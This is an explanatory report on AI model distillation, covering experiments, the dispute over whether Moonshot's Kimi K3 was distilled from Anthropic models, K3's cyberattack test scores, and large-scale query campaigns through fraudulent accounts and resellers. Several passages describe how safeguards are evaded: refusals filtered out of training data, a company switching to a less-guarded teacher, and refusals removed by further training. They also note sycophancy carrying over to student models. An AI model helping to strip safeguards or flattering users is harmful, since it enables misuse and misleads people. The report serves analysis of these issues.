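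*On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) tests the distinction directly in an artificial setting. It uses 25 invented facts, each a table of random entries that a model could not work out by reasoning. The student learned 20 of them in its initial training and never saw the other five. The skill to be taught was looking up facts in the right order and carrying each result into the next step. Distillation taught the student this skill but not the five missing facts. The teacher only grades what the student writes, so the student would have to guess a random entry before the teacher could reward it.

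Plain imitation does not have that limit, because the teacher's text can include the fact. But the 6,000 ChatGPT questions that raised LLaMA's score on Natural Questions probably taught it few of the facts it needed, since they matched the style of the test's questions but were not the test itself. The gain in factual accuracy probably came mostly from helping LLaMA recall facts from its pre-training and give them briefly.

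The choice of training prompts is a rival explanation. It mattered in the same experiment, where broad conversations lowered the score and targeted questions raised it. This explanation also fits the IFEval result, because Hong and colleagues gave that test to the student they had trained on mathematics. It fits the science result less well, because the student had 20,000 science questions to learn from, though they may have been the wrong kind for a multiple-choice test.

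Some tests may also have left little room to improve. On HealthBench and IFEval the teacher was only nine or ten points ahead, so the student could not have gained 40. But a lack of room can't explain the result on GPQA Diamond, where the teacher was 43 points ahead and the student gained less than one point.

That science result also fits poorly with the idea that distillation draws out hidden skill. The untrained model gained 18 points on GPQA Diamond just by writing a trace, so it had considerable unused ability, yet training drew out almost none of it. The idea fits the remaining 25 points of the gap better, because they look more like missing knowledge. The student gained only 1.5 points when it trained with its traces switched on. The different results for mathematics and science therefore probably have more than one cause.

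The web agents are a harder test because the students began near zero. They may have already known how to read a page and click a button, and only needed to combine these skills. The largest gains fit this reading, since they came from checking steps and answers and from escaping repetitive loops, which are habits more than facts. But if any skill that appears after training counts as one the model nearly had, nothing could disprove the explanation. It needs evidence from before training, such as the scores Qwen3-4B achieved with a trace.

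Distillation can also improve a student on tasks outside its training. In *AgentArk* (2026), students trained on school mathematics also got better at answering multi-step factual questions, reading long documents and summarising, and the larger students improved most consistently. In *MIND* (2026), by contrast, ordinary distillation made a student with 1.5 billion weights worse on tasks that differed slightly from its training. Small models seem more likely to memorise the teacher's examples, while larger ones can apply what they learn elsewhere. Size also affects how much knowledge a model holds. Among R1's students, a Llama model with 70 billion weights beat the 32-billion Qwen model on GPQA Diamond, by 65.2% to 62.1%, but not on AIME.

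### Students that pass their teachers

Gudibande and colleagues thought an imitator could at best roughly match its teacher. In two of the more recent experiments, a student did slightly better than its teacher.

Ye and colleagues' largest student, with 14 billion weights, outscored its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, on all four sets of chat prompts. On the main set, with GPT-4o as the judge, it scored 52.1 against the teacher's 51.7. But it had scored 50.0 before any distillation, and on one of the other sets it was already 0.1 points ahead of the teacher. Since an ordinary 14-billion-weight model scores about as well as GPT-5-Chat on these prompts, the test doesn't measure most of what separates them.

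In the other case, Hong and colleagues' student, with its reasoning traces switched on, scored 68.8% on AIME 2025 against the teacher's 67.1%, a difference of half a problem out of 30. The student trailed GPT-5.2 on the other six tests, including by 24 points in science.

A student can outperform its teacher, as some of Stanton and colleagues' image classifiers did. A student language model already has abilities from pre-training, and a developer can discard the teacher's wrong answers or reward correct solutions that don't resemble the teacher's. The developer can also add reinforcement learning after distillation, which DeepSeek expected would improve R1's students substantially. Any lead a student gained from reinforcement learning would come largely from its own practice.

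### How much computing power distillation saves

The experiments above compare scores, but distillation can also be judged by how much computing power it saves. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, considers companies with about a tenth of the computing power of the leading ones. It estimates that distillation can reduce the computing power they need several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

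Epoch AI's estimate starts with the models distilled from R1. A model trained without distillation would have needed several times more pre-training computation to match their scores on GPQA Diamond, and hundreds of times more or beyond that on MATH-500. Because these savings vary so much between tests, Epoch AI distrusts them and looks for broader evidence. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth of the training tokens. Other improvements contributed too, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as the most that distillation could have saved. It also considers OpenAI's "mini" models, which probably have several times fewer weights than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time.

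These cases measure different savings, one in training data and the other in weights, and Epoch AI calls its evidence patchy. The chat scores from Ye and colleagues suggest a smaller saving. After distillation, their 3-billion-parameter student scored about the same as a 7-billion-parameter model without distillation, and their 7-billion-parameter student scored slightly better than a 14-billion-parameter one, so distillation helped roughly as much as doubling the model's size.

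Epoch AI doubts that distillation cuts the computing power a developer needs tenfold. Small students lose capability, and Epoch would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of skills. Distilled models may also do better on popular tests than in general use, and OpenAI's mini models are often weak at recalling facts. Learning to reason in many different settings usually takes large-scale reinforcement learning, which the imitator still has to do itself. If distillation cut the computing power needed fivefold, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would still have only half of what it needed. For a single narrow skill, the saving could be much larger.

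### From small students to frontier models

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, 40 times as many as the largest student in these experiments. Luo and colleagues say they tested no model with more than 9 billion weights and don't know whether their gains would persist in larger ones.

It isn't obvious how a larger base model would change the results. It would know more, and *AgentArk* suggests it would apply the teacher's lessons more widely, but it would also have less unused ability for distillation to draw out. Luo and colleagues' 9-billion-parameter student gained seven points, half as many as the 4-billion-parameter one, although it started higher and finished slightly ahead.

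The tests also limit what these experiments can show. Many use short questions whose answers a program or another model can check, and in a competition with 30 problems, each problem solved changes the score by more than three percentage points. Frontier models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In the experiment closest to that kind of work, the 4-billion-parameter student scored 37% on coding after training, while its teacher, which was not one of the strongest models available, scored 78%.

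## What suspected copies of frontier models lack

The researchers in the experiments knew what they had trained their student models on, but only Moonshot knows what Kimi K3 was trained on. Outsiders have to infer how much it learned from other companies' models by looking at what it can and can't do.

### The accusation and the replies

Moonshot released K3 on 16 July 2026. Six days later, White House official Michael Kratsios wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable* adds that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was considering sanctions. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* that AI researchers pointed to the lack of evidence for the charge.

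Moonshot's head of enterprise business, Huang Zhenxin, had denied similar rumours the day before Kratsios's post. He told reporters that K3's gains came from original design work, not from distilling existing models, as Li Yutong (李 2026) reports in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*. After the post, a Moonshot team member named Randy Xia gave the release dates as 1 July for Fable and 15 July for K3, and joked that Moonshot must have set a Guinness record by researching, distilling, training and releasing a frontier model in fifteen days. The financial news site Wallstreetcn carried his reply in *白宫高官指控Kimi"偷师"Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* (华尔街见闻). China's Commerce Ministry also rejected the charge, while arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to the summary accompanying CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

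Xia's joke answers a stronger claim than Kratsios made. Nobody could pre-train a model of K3's size in fifteen days, but a developer could add a teacher model's answers to the last stages of training. The dates limit how much K3 could have learned from Fable, but not how much it could have learned from Anthropic's older models, which had been available for months.

Anthropic's own evidence points mainly to those older models. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which Anthropic published in September, accuses Moonshot of passing its own customers' requests to Claude, Anthropic's family of models, and keeping some of the answers for training. In one ten-day sample, the great majority of the requests went to Opus, a less capable model than Fable. Across all the misuse the report covers, Anthropic found only one distillation case involving Fable or its more restricted sibling Mythos,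 and the only attempt on Fable it describes was by Zhipu, another Chinese company. So there is fairly detailed evidence, though from a competitor, that Moonshot distilled Claude models, but much less public evidence that it distilled Fable in particular.

### What Moonshot designed itself

Moonshot AI could not have learned how to build Kimi K3 from Claude's answers, even with a complete record of them. The model card for *Kimi K3* lists 93 layers, and much of the design differs from the standard one.

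In a standard language model, each layer compares every token with all the earlier ones, so a text twice as long takes about four times the work. In K3, 69 layers instead use Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a running summary of fixed size, so the work only doubles. The other 24 layers still make the full comparison. A second change lets a layer use the results of much earlier layers directly, rather than only the output of the layer before it. K3 also divides much of each layer into 896 small networks called experts. It uses 16 of them for each token, along with two that it always uses, so each token involves only about 104 billion of the model's 2.8 trillion weights.

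Moonshot AI estimates in its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), that these changes and better training methods made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as its predecessor, K2. Moonshot published the design, so other developers can check and reuse it.

According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, from the newsletter GenAI Assembling, Moonshot's later training used reinforcement learning to produce nine teacher models, covering three fields at three levels of reasoning effort, and then distilled them into one model. Moonshot also created 51.2 million temporary simulated computers for training and testing. K3 is therefore a distilled model whether or not the accusation is true, and Moonshot made at least nine of its teachers.

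Moonshot could still have trained on Claude's answers before the reinforcement learning began, or had Claude grade attempts during it.

### Near the frontier in general tests

Moonshot compared K3 with Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8. The table shows some of the results. DeepSWE, FrontierSWE and SWE Marathon test software engineering, BrowseComp tests web research, and Humanity's Last Exam consists of very hard academic questions. GDPval-AA rates professional work on the Elo scale used in chess, and the other scores are out of 100.

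| Test | Kimi K3 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 59.0 |
| FrontierSWE | 81.2 | 86.6 | 71.3 | 66.7 |
| SWE Marathon | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 | 40.0 |
| BrowseComp | 91.2 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 84.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 93.5 | 92.6 | 94.1 | 91.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 | 49.8 |
| GDPval-AA v2 (Elo) | 1668 | 1760 | 1748 | 1600 |

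K3 beat Opus 4.8, the more likely teacher, on every benchmark here except Humanity's Last Exam. By the usual Elo formula, the GDPval ratings imply that a judge would prefer Fable's work to K3's about 63% of the time. K3 scored ten points below Fable on Humanity's Last Exam. That gap looks like missing knowledge, which distillation adds less readily than skill. However, Sol scored only one point higher than K3 on that exam, and nobody has accused OpenAI of copying Sol from Claude.

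Some of these comparisons favour K3. Moonshot ran it at maximum effort and used different supporting software for different models. When Fable refused a request, Opus 4.8 answered instead, which may have lowered Fable's scores. Still, the GDPval ratings come from an independent tester, Artificial Analysis. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that K3 also came second to Fable on another of that firm's tests of office work. It adds that Moonshot did not price K3 as a discount substitute. Moonshot concedes that K3 trails Fable and Sol overall and that users will notice the difference.

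Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, thought K3's scores modestly overstated its practical ability. In *On Kimi K3*, he guesses that it was about six months behind the best American models overall. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that its base model was about eight months behind. Mowshowitz considers K3's later training closer to the frontier, in part because of distillation. Training on another company's answers would produce this pattern, but so would a shortage of chips for pre-training or skill at the later stages.

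### Far behind in attacks on computer systems

In the week after K3's release, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation jointly tested how well it could attack software and networks. K3 scored much lower on these tests than on general ones.

UK AISI / CAISI (2026) used ExploitBench, a public test that gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The model gets partial credit for progress towards a full exploit, which gives the attacker control. The institutes also used The Last Ones, a simulated company network where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was the strongest open-weight model at such work before K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the ExploitBench scores to one decimal place.

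| Result | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Full exploits, out of 41 | 20 (average) | 0 | 0 |
| Average step reached in the network, out of 32 | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

K3 produced no full exploits in 41 tasks, while the leading US models succeeded on about half. Chance can't explain this difference. If K3 had a 7% chance of success on each task, it would fail all 41 only about one time in twenty, so its true rate is probably below 7%.

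K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The two best models completed it in six and seven of ten. The institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone gives it a way in, although the simulation had no defenders.

These are preliminary results from a small set of tests. The institutes also switched off the safeguards around the American models to measure the models' full capabilities, so an ordinary customer would get less help from them than the scores suggest.

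### Can a student learn what its teacher refuses to show?

The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the contrast between K3's general and cyber scores. Anthropic runs classifiers, separate programs that check requests and answers and block advanced requests for help with cyberattacks. A developer who collected Claude's answers would therefore get plenty of programming and office work but very few attacks, and a model trained on those answers would have the same gap.

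According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to distil Fable's cyber skills before releasing GLM-5.3, but the safeguards degraded the results so much that it gave up. Its staff then switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged the safeguards weaker. A teacher model's refusals can therefore deprive an imitator of useful data, at least until the imitator finds a model that refuses less.

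If the explanation is right, K3 should be worse at cyber tasks than models of similar general ability, but the evidence is mixed. Mowshowitz quotes a security researcher who found K3 worse than Grok 4.5 on most of a private set of security tests, even though K3 ranks above models from Grok's maker on a broad index of ability. On a different private test, K3 did about as well as GPT-5.5 and a tier below Sol, which is roughly what its general scores would predict.

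K3's lag in months also looks fairly ordinary. Before K3's release, the UK institute found that the best open-weight models matched closed models from four to seven months earlier on cyber tasks, according to *Import AI 465* by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on a set of 70 narrow tasks and almost seven months behind on the simulated network. K3 beat GLM-5.2 on both of the joint tests. If K3's lag in cyber skills were also four to seven months, it would be close to the six months Mowshowitz gives for K3 as a whole, and there would be little extra lag in cyber skills for the teacher's refusals to explain.

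A lag of a few months can still produce a large difference in scores, because small weaknesses accumulate over a long task. Suppose a model must complete 32 equally difficult steps in a row. If it succeeds at each step 93% of the time, it will finish about one attempt in ten. At 98.7%, it will finish about two in three. A difference of less than six percentage points per step is therefore enough to produce roughly the results that K3 and the best American models got on the simulated network. On many general tests, all the strong models score near the maximum, so they look closer in ability than they are.

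A shortage of computing power could produce such a lag without any distillation. But the evidence on Moonshot's chips is disputed, because Kratsios also accused the company of having Nvidia chips that US export rules restrict. Schwartz reported in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies' Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* that the Commerce Department was investigating Chinese companies' access to such chips. If Moonshot had more computing power than it admits, a shortage would explain less of the lag.

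Moonshot may instead have put little cyber work into K3's training. This would produce the same weakness as a teacher model's refusals, and only someone who knew what was in the training data could tell which was the cause. Developers can choose to train in this field, as Zhipu did when it built its own practice challenges from public records of security flaws before looking for a teacher model to solve them.

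Defensive work is a useful comparison because safeguards should block less of it. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (October 2026) includes a task in which models find published reports about a threat and explain why they are relevant. K3 scored 0.86, GLM-5.3 scored 0.90 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.96. The gap is far smaller than on ExploitBench, as we would expect if refusals explain the difference. But a Qwen model with only 27 billion weights scored 0.93, so the task is probably too easy to show much about how K3 differs from frontier models.

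A result from biology counts more directly against the explanation. Mowshowitz reports that K3 beat both Opus and GPT-5.5 on GeneBench-Pro, a test of judgement in computational biology, while Fable refused most of the requests. If Fable was K3's teacher, K3 became good at work Fable mostly refused to do, and if Opus was, K3 outperformed its teacher.

A student can acquire some abilities that its teacher withholds, through pre-training, other teachers or its own practice. Refusals may have made K3 somewhat worse at attacks. The ordinary lag behind the frontier seems to explain more of the gap, and that lag would exist even if Moonshot had never used Claude.

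### GLM 5.1 and its alleged teacher

In an April 2026 memorandum, the White House stated that secretly distilled models do not match the full performance of the original, though they may seem comparable on selected tests. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, countered the next day that Zhipu's GLM 5.1 had outperformed Opus 4.6, the model it was allegedly distilled from, on a private security test.

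The test has ten scenarios based on real flaws that Lebovic's team had found, one of them at a major American bank. A model passes a scenario only if it finds and exploits the flaw. The flaws are not public, so a developer could not have trained on the answers. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, another model allegedly distilled from Opus 4.6, also did better than Opus in many scenarios. The previous large Qwen model had done very badly on this test despite good public scores, so the improvement was recent.

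GLM 5.1, a suspected copy, outscored its alleged teacher on a test that GLM's developer could not have prepared for. The experiments in which students slightly outscored their teachers make this less surprising, but GLM 5.1's lead was in a demanding practical field. The newer Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both beat GLM 5.1, so the result does not show that a copy has reached the frontier.

GLM 5.1's success is weaker evidence about what a teacher can withhold. Zhipu's staff later judged Opus 4.6 less guarded than Fable, so GLM 5.1 may have had a teacher that would help with much security work. If Lebovic's team tested Opus with its usual safeguards on, refusals could also have lowered Opus's score. Distillation is also only alleged here, and if Zhipu trained GLM 5.1 mostly by other means, we can learn little about distillation from its success.

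### Why safeguards stay behind

K3 attempted every kind of attack the two institutes asked for, and its safeguards did not stop it. Anthropic warns that its safeguards do not transfer when another company distils Claude. A student model can learn much else from its teacher without learning the teacher's safeguards, for several reasons.

Some safeguards are separate from the model, such as classifiers like Anthropic's and the systems that ban accounts or ask customers for proof of identity. UK AISI and CAISI could switch such protections off for their tests without retraining the American models. A distiller trains the student on the teacher's text and never receives these systems, so the student acquires none of them. The smiths on Tanegashima, by contrast, reproduced the snap lock because it was part of the gun.

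Other safeguards are refusal habits trained into the model's weights. A student could learn these habits by imitation if its training data contained enough refusals, but the data usually doesn't. Developers ask the teacher mostly about programming, mathematics and office work, where it has little reason to refuse. They then discard answers that don't solve the problem, including any refusals. This ordinary check for correct answers can leave the student without the safeguards even if the developer isn't trying to remove them.

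The student's developer can still add safeguards. In its first accusations against Chinese companies, in February 2026, Anthropic claimed that DeepSeek had used Claude to write replies to politically sensitive questions that would satisfy censors, as Interconnects recounts. If so, DeepSeek used a teacher model to help train in a restriction it wanted. Moonshot's launch announcement for K3 says almost nothing about the risks of misuse, as Mowshowitz complains. Any refusals Moonshot did train in would not last long, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove them with further training.

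Distillation may transfer less useful habits more easily. K3 scored close to Claude on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, and Mowshowitz wonders how much of this comes from distillation. A student model's training data contains far more examples of a habit that appears in thousands of ordinary answers than of a refusal that the developer deleted. But many chatbots are sycophantic, so the similarity does not prove where K3's habit came from.

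### How much comes from the model's own attempts

Few outside observers doubt that Chinese companies use American models' answers. They disagree about how much of those companies' progress depends on it.

Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, argues that distillation matters less than it used to because the best models now depend on large-scale reinforcement learning. Most of the computing power for that training is used to generate the model's own attempts, which another model's answers cannot replace. He adds that training on a teacher's outputs sometimes makes a student worse for reasons that are hard to predict, so learning to use those outputs well is a research problem. When K3 came out, he concluded in *Kimi K3* that distillation had contributed "at most to a relatively small degree".

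DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an early version of R1, from a base model by reinforcement learning alone, and it learned to reason without starting from worked solutions. Its answers were harder to read than R1's, but it showed that a company can train a model to reason without a teacher model. A Chinese company that lost access to Claude could also pay human experts to write worked solutions, as American developers do, though this would be slower and more expensive.

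K3's quality is weaker evidence that Moonshot did more than distill other models, because it shows that K3's makers are skilled but not what they trained it on. The technical report is better evidence. It describes nine teacher models and millions of simulated computers, which imply that Moonshot did a great deal of its own reinforcement learning. Dean Ball, who worked at the White House and then joined OpenAI, also doubted that distillation could explain K3's performance, and he had no obvious reason to flatter a competitor.

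Lambert thinks that when a company has no training set-up for a skill, some data from the leading model can quickly bring a massive improvement. He estimated that the exchanges Anthropic had reported by February could contain 150 to 400 billion tokens. That much data could noticeably improve a model's later training. By comparison, the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, which he worked on, had about 20 billion tokens.

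It is also hard to divide the credit between the two methods, because distillation can make reinforcement learning more efficient. Suppose a model solves 0.1% of a set of hard problems, so it needs about 1,000 attempts for each success that reinforcement learning can reward. If training on a teacher's answers raises the rate to 2%, it needs only about 50. Reinforcement learning might then raise the rate from 2% to 60%. Almost all of the gain in percentage points would come from the model's own attempts, but without the teacher, each success in the early stages would have needed twenty times as much computing power. So Lambert can be right that most of the improvement comes from reinforcement learning, even if distillation saves a company a lot of time and money.

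Anthropic argues that a student model that learns to reason from Claude also improves at skills the exchanges hardly mention, including dangerous ones in cyber and biology, because general reasoning drives performance on nearly every task. In its own experiments, it found significant gains in coding, reasoning and agentic work from fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected.

Anthropic gives no figures for these gains, and it has a commercial interest in persuading governments that distillation is harmful. The independent experiments had mixed results. In *AgentArk*, training on mathematics helped student models with other kinds of task, whereas Hong and colleagues' student model improved greatly in mathematics and hardly at all in science. Anthropic can see what a company asked Claude, but not how much Claude's answers contributed to a model that was also trained on other data.

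Anthropic's finding also fits poorly with The Decoder's explanation of K3's weak cyber scores. If reasoning learned from ordinary programming carries over to attacks, a student model can still learn part of the skill from a teacher that refuses to discuss attacks. Both accounts could be partly true if general reasoning gives the student some ability but it still lacks practice at the final, hardest steps. K3's ExploitBench results seem to fit this, since it made partial progress but produced no full exploit.

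Comparing the overall gap between American and Chinese AI cannot settle the dispute. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published in October 2026 by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, tracks the gap using Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines more than 50 tests. The American lead fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when R1 appeared, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. A later comparison puts Fable 5 at 163 and K3 at 158. SCSP supports stronger action against distillation but accepts that such figures cannot separate the effects of distillation from those of good Chinese engineering.

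In a preliminary result that Mowshowitz cites, K3 was exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. If distilling Fable had given Moonshot a sudden advantage, K3 should have been above that trend. But earlier distillation may have helped to create the trend, so K3's place on it does not show that distillation contributes little. The five-point gap is between two models from the summer, and Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1.

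## Getting hold of the original, and whether its maker can withhold it

Once the traders had sold Tokitaka the two guns and left Tanegashima, they could not stop his smiths from studying them. A copier who bought or captured a gun could take it apart, measure it again a year later and lend it to another smith. A developer who wants to distil a frontier model through a paid interface must query it thousands or millions of times, and the owner can watch the queries, limit them or close the account.

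The difference is smaller than it looks, because the developer copying the model keeps the answers. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation was attractive because one expensive query could be used repeatedly. An American model solves a difficult problem once, and a Chinese team saves the solution and can train on it at any time. Closing the team's account prevents further answers but does not remove the saved ones.

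### Two bans on selling guns

In 1622 James I issued a proclamation against unlicensed traders in New England, partly because they were selling muskets and powder to Native people, and in 1630 Charles I expressly forbade such sales. Massachusetts also made it illegal for colonists to mend Native people's guns. In 1628 Plymouth Colony arrested the trader Thomas Morton for selling guns and teaching his customers to shoot, and shipped him to England, but he was back the next year. Silverman's history of the trade shows that the bans failed. Buyers the English refused could go to the Dutch or the French.

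In the more ambitious Brussels Conference Act of 1890, the colonial powers agreed to keep modern rifles and cartridges out of most of tropical Africa, but still allowed the sale of old-fashioned flintlocks. The treaty covered Freetown and the Gold Coast, two of the places Samori Touré looked to for rifles. It did not disarm him, and it is hard to tell how much it contributed to his shortages, because the French advance also cut into his supplies.

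A ban was more likely to hurt Samori than a seventeenth-century musketeer, because Samori's rifles needed factory-made cartridges. His suppliers could cut him off after the sale, as the provider of a hosted model can cut off a company that rents it. But neither ban could have done much to prevent copying. A government has to stop most guns to keep an enemy unarmed, but it would have to stop every gun to keep a smith from getting one to study.

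### What Anthropic counted

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), it accused three Chinese developers of getting access anyway, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 16 million exchanges, each a request and Claude's answer. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic traced the accounts through internet addresses and data attached to the requests, and some of that data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

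The numbers in Anthropic's September report are much larger. The daily averages below assume that each campaign ran throughout the period given.

| Company | Exchanges (at least) | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
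| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

DeepSeek's total is smaller than Moonshot's, but at its July rate it would have reached about 80 million exchanges in three months. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a letter to US lawmakers in which Anthropic gave an earlier count for Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges, made through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Those dates overlap with the table's period for Alibaba, so the two figures can't be added.

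An exchange is also not the same as a training example. Zhipu used most of its exchanges in one ten-day period to clean up material it had already collected.

These counts come from Anthropic, an interested party that competes with the companies it accuses and supports American restrictions on selling chips to China. In February it argued that distillation explains much of the progress others cite as proof that the restrictions don't work. Outsiders cannot check the counts because only Anthropic has the records.

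The US government has made similar accusations. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), including StepFun, which is not on Anthropic's lists. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development rather than a supplement to it. But they list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, although R1 came out in January 2025 and GPT-5 the following August. Perhaps they meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. They also say, without giving evidence, that Moonshot took significant data from Fable to train K3. Anthropic's report of the same week describes no such attempt.

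The documents that Reuters reviewed are better evidence that the practice is common, because Chinese researchers, companies and officials wrote them. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the material before training smaller Qwen models on it. A team from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating several AI agents, then used the plans to train a smaller model to write its own. Other records describe companies that built software to automate the process and hired specialists to prepare the data. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes an earlier review of more than 80 papers and patents, which found military researchers training on the outputs of OpenAI's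 and Anthropic's models.

Government documents that Reuters reviewed encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but do not tell companies to distil American models. The papers mostly involve older models and modest amounts of data, so they do not confirm a figure like 151 million.

### Replies from China

The accused companies have said little. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai (Zhipu's name abroad) did not immediately respond to questions about the agencies' accusations. Alibaba also had not answered the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, by the time the paper published Chen and Zhang's article on the June letter, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026).

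Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, called the agencies' accusations unfounded and credited China's progress to its own technological strength. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry repeated its argument that American companies distil models too, and that it threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies. After Anthropic's September report, the foreign ministry objected again to what it called distortion and smears, according to Now財經's *【AI大戰】Anthropic:阿里「蒸餾」攻擊最猛烈 月之暗面借Claude「過橋」*.

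Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told the Global Times that Anthropic was trying to kick away the ladder. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) makes the fullest case for this view. It notes that American universities trained Alpaca and Vicuna on material from GPT models without anyone calling it theft, and that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. Its claim that American companies also distil Chinese models is weaker, because its example is Composer 2, which the coding company Cursor built on Kimi K2.5. Moonshot had published Kimi K2.5's weights for anyone to download, so Cursor did not need to distil it.

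The charge of double standards is fair on whether distillation is wrong, but it has no bearing on how much of it took place. The replies dispute Washington's motives and the importance of distillation, but not the specific accounts or figures.

### The market in resold access

Qian writes in *How to Use Banned US Models in China* that American companies restrict access from China to models such as Claude, and that China's national firewall blocks the companies' services, although the government has formally banned only ChatGPT. Resellers known as "transfer stations" get around both barriers by passing customers' requests to the American company through accounts the resellers control.

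Resellers operate openly on sites such as Taobao and Telegram, and ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, found Claude for as little as 10% of the official price. Uren puts the usual discount as high as 70–90%. They can charge so little because they collect free credits for new accounts, divide one subscription among several people, or sell copies of their customers' conversations. Some charge for a frontier model but supply a cheaper one.

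Most of this business has nothing to do with distillation. The buyers include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists. But their conversations are useful training data, and a developer who buys the transcripts never has to query the model. Anthropic found that SenseTime had bought such transcripts. It also concluded that MiniMax had used a shell company to set up its own reseller, which offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, presumably to collect customers' conversations.

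Tokitaka saw his gun hit a target before he bought it, but the buyer of a transcript can't be sure which model wrote it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) compared 17 resale services with the official ones and found frequent failures and false claims about which model customers were getting. A developer who trains on such transcripts may be learning from a much weaker teacher than it paid for.

### Watching customers and checking identities

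A single distillation request can look like any other. Anthropic's example is a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, which many honest customers might write. It becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts.

Limits on individual accounts do little against a large enough network. In the ten-day sample from Moonshot, 5,380 accounts sent almost 300,000 requests, fewer than six a day each. Anthropic therefore looks for signs that link accounts, and tries to identify the organisation behind them before it acts. The organisation may still have replacements ready. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved to another group, which was also carrying requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

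Stricter detection also catches more honest customers. Suppose a company has a million accounts, of which 5,000 belong to distillers, and its detector catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

distillers flagged = 5,000 × 0.95 = 4,750

honest customers flagged = 995,000 × 0.01 = 9,950

About two-thirds of the flagged accounts would belong to honest customers. A company can ban fewer of them by requiring more evidence, but then it lets more distillers through. NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend subtly altering answers when a company suspects distillation. This makes the problem worse, because honest customers can appeal a ban but may never find out that they are getting slightly worse answers.

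American companies could detect more distillation by sharing information, since the same network may query several of them. They have begun to do this through the Frontier Model Forum, but Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that uncertainty about antitrust law limits what they share.

Identity checks make each account more expensive to open. Anthropic can ask customers it finds suspicious to prove their identity, and bans those who fail. But resellers use forged documents, and Uren describes agents who travel to poor countries and recruit real people to complete the checks in person. A reseller can spread the expense of passing these checks over many customers. Honest users face the checks too, and some may prefer a rival that doesn't require them.

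### Hiding the reasoning and refusing requests

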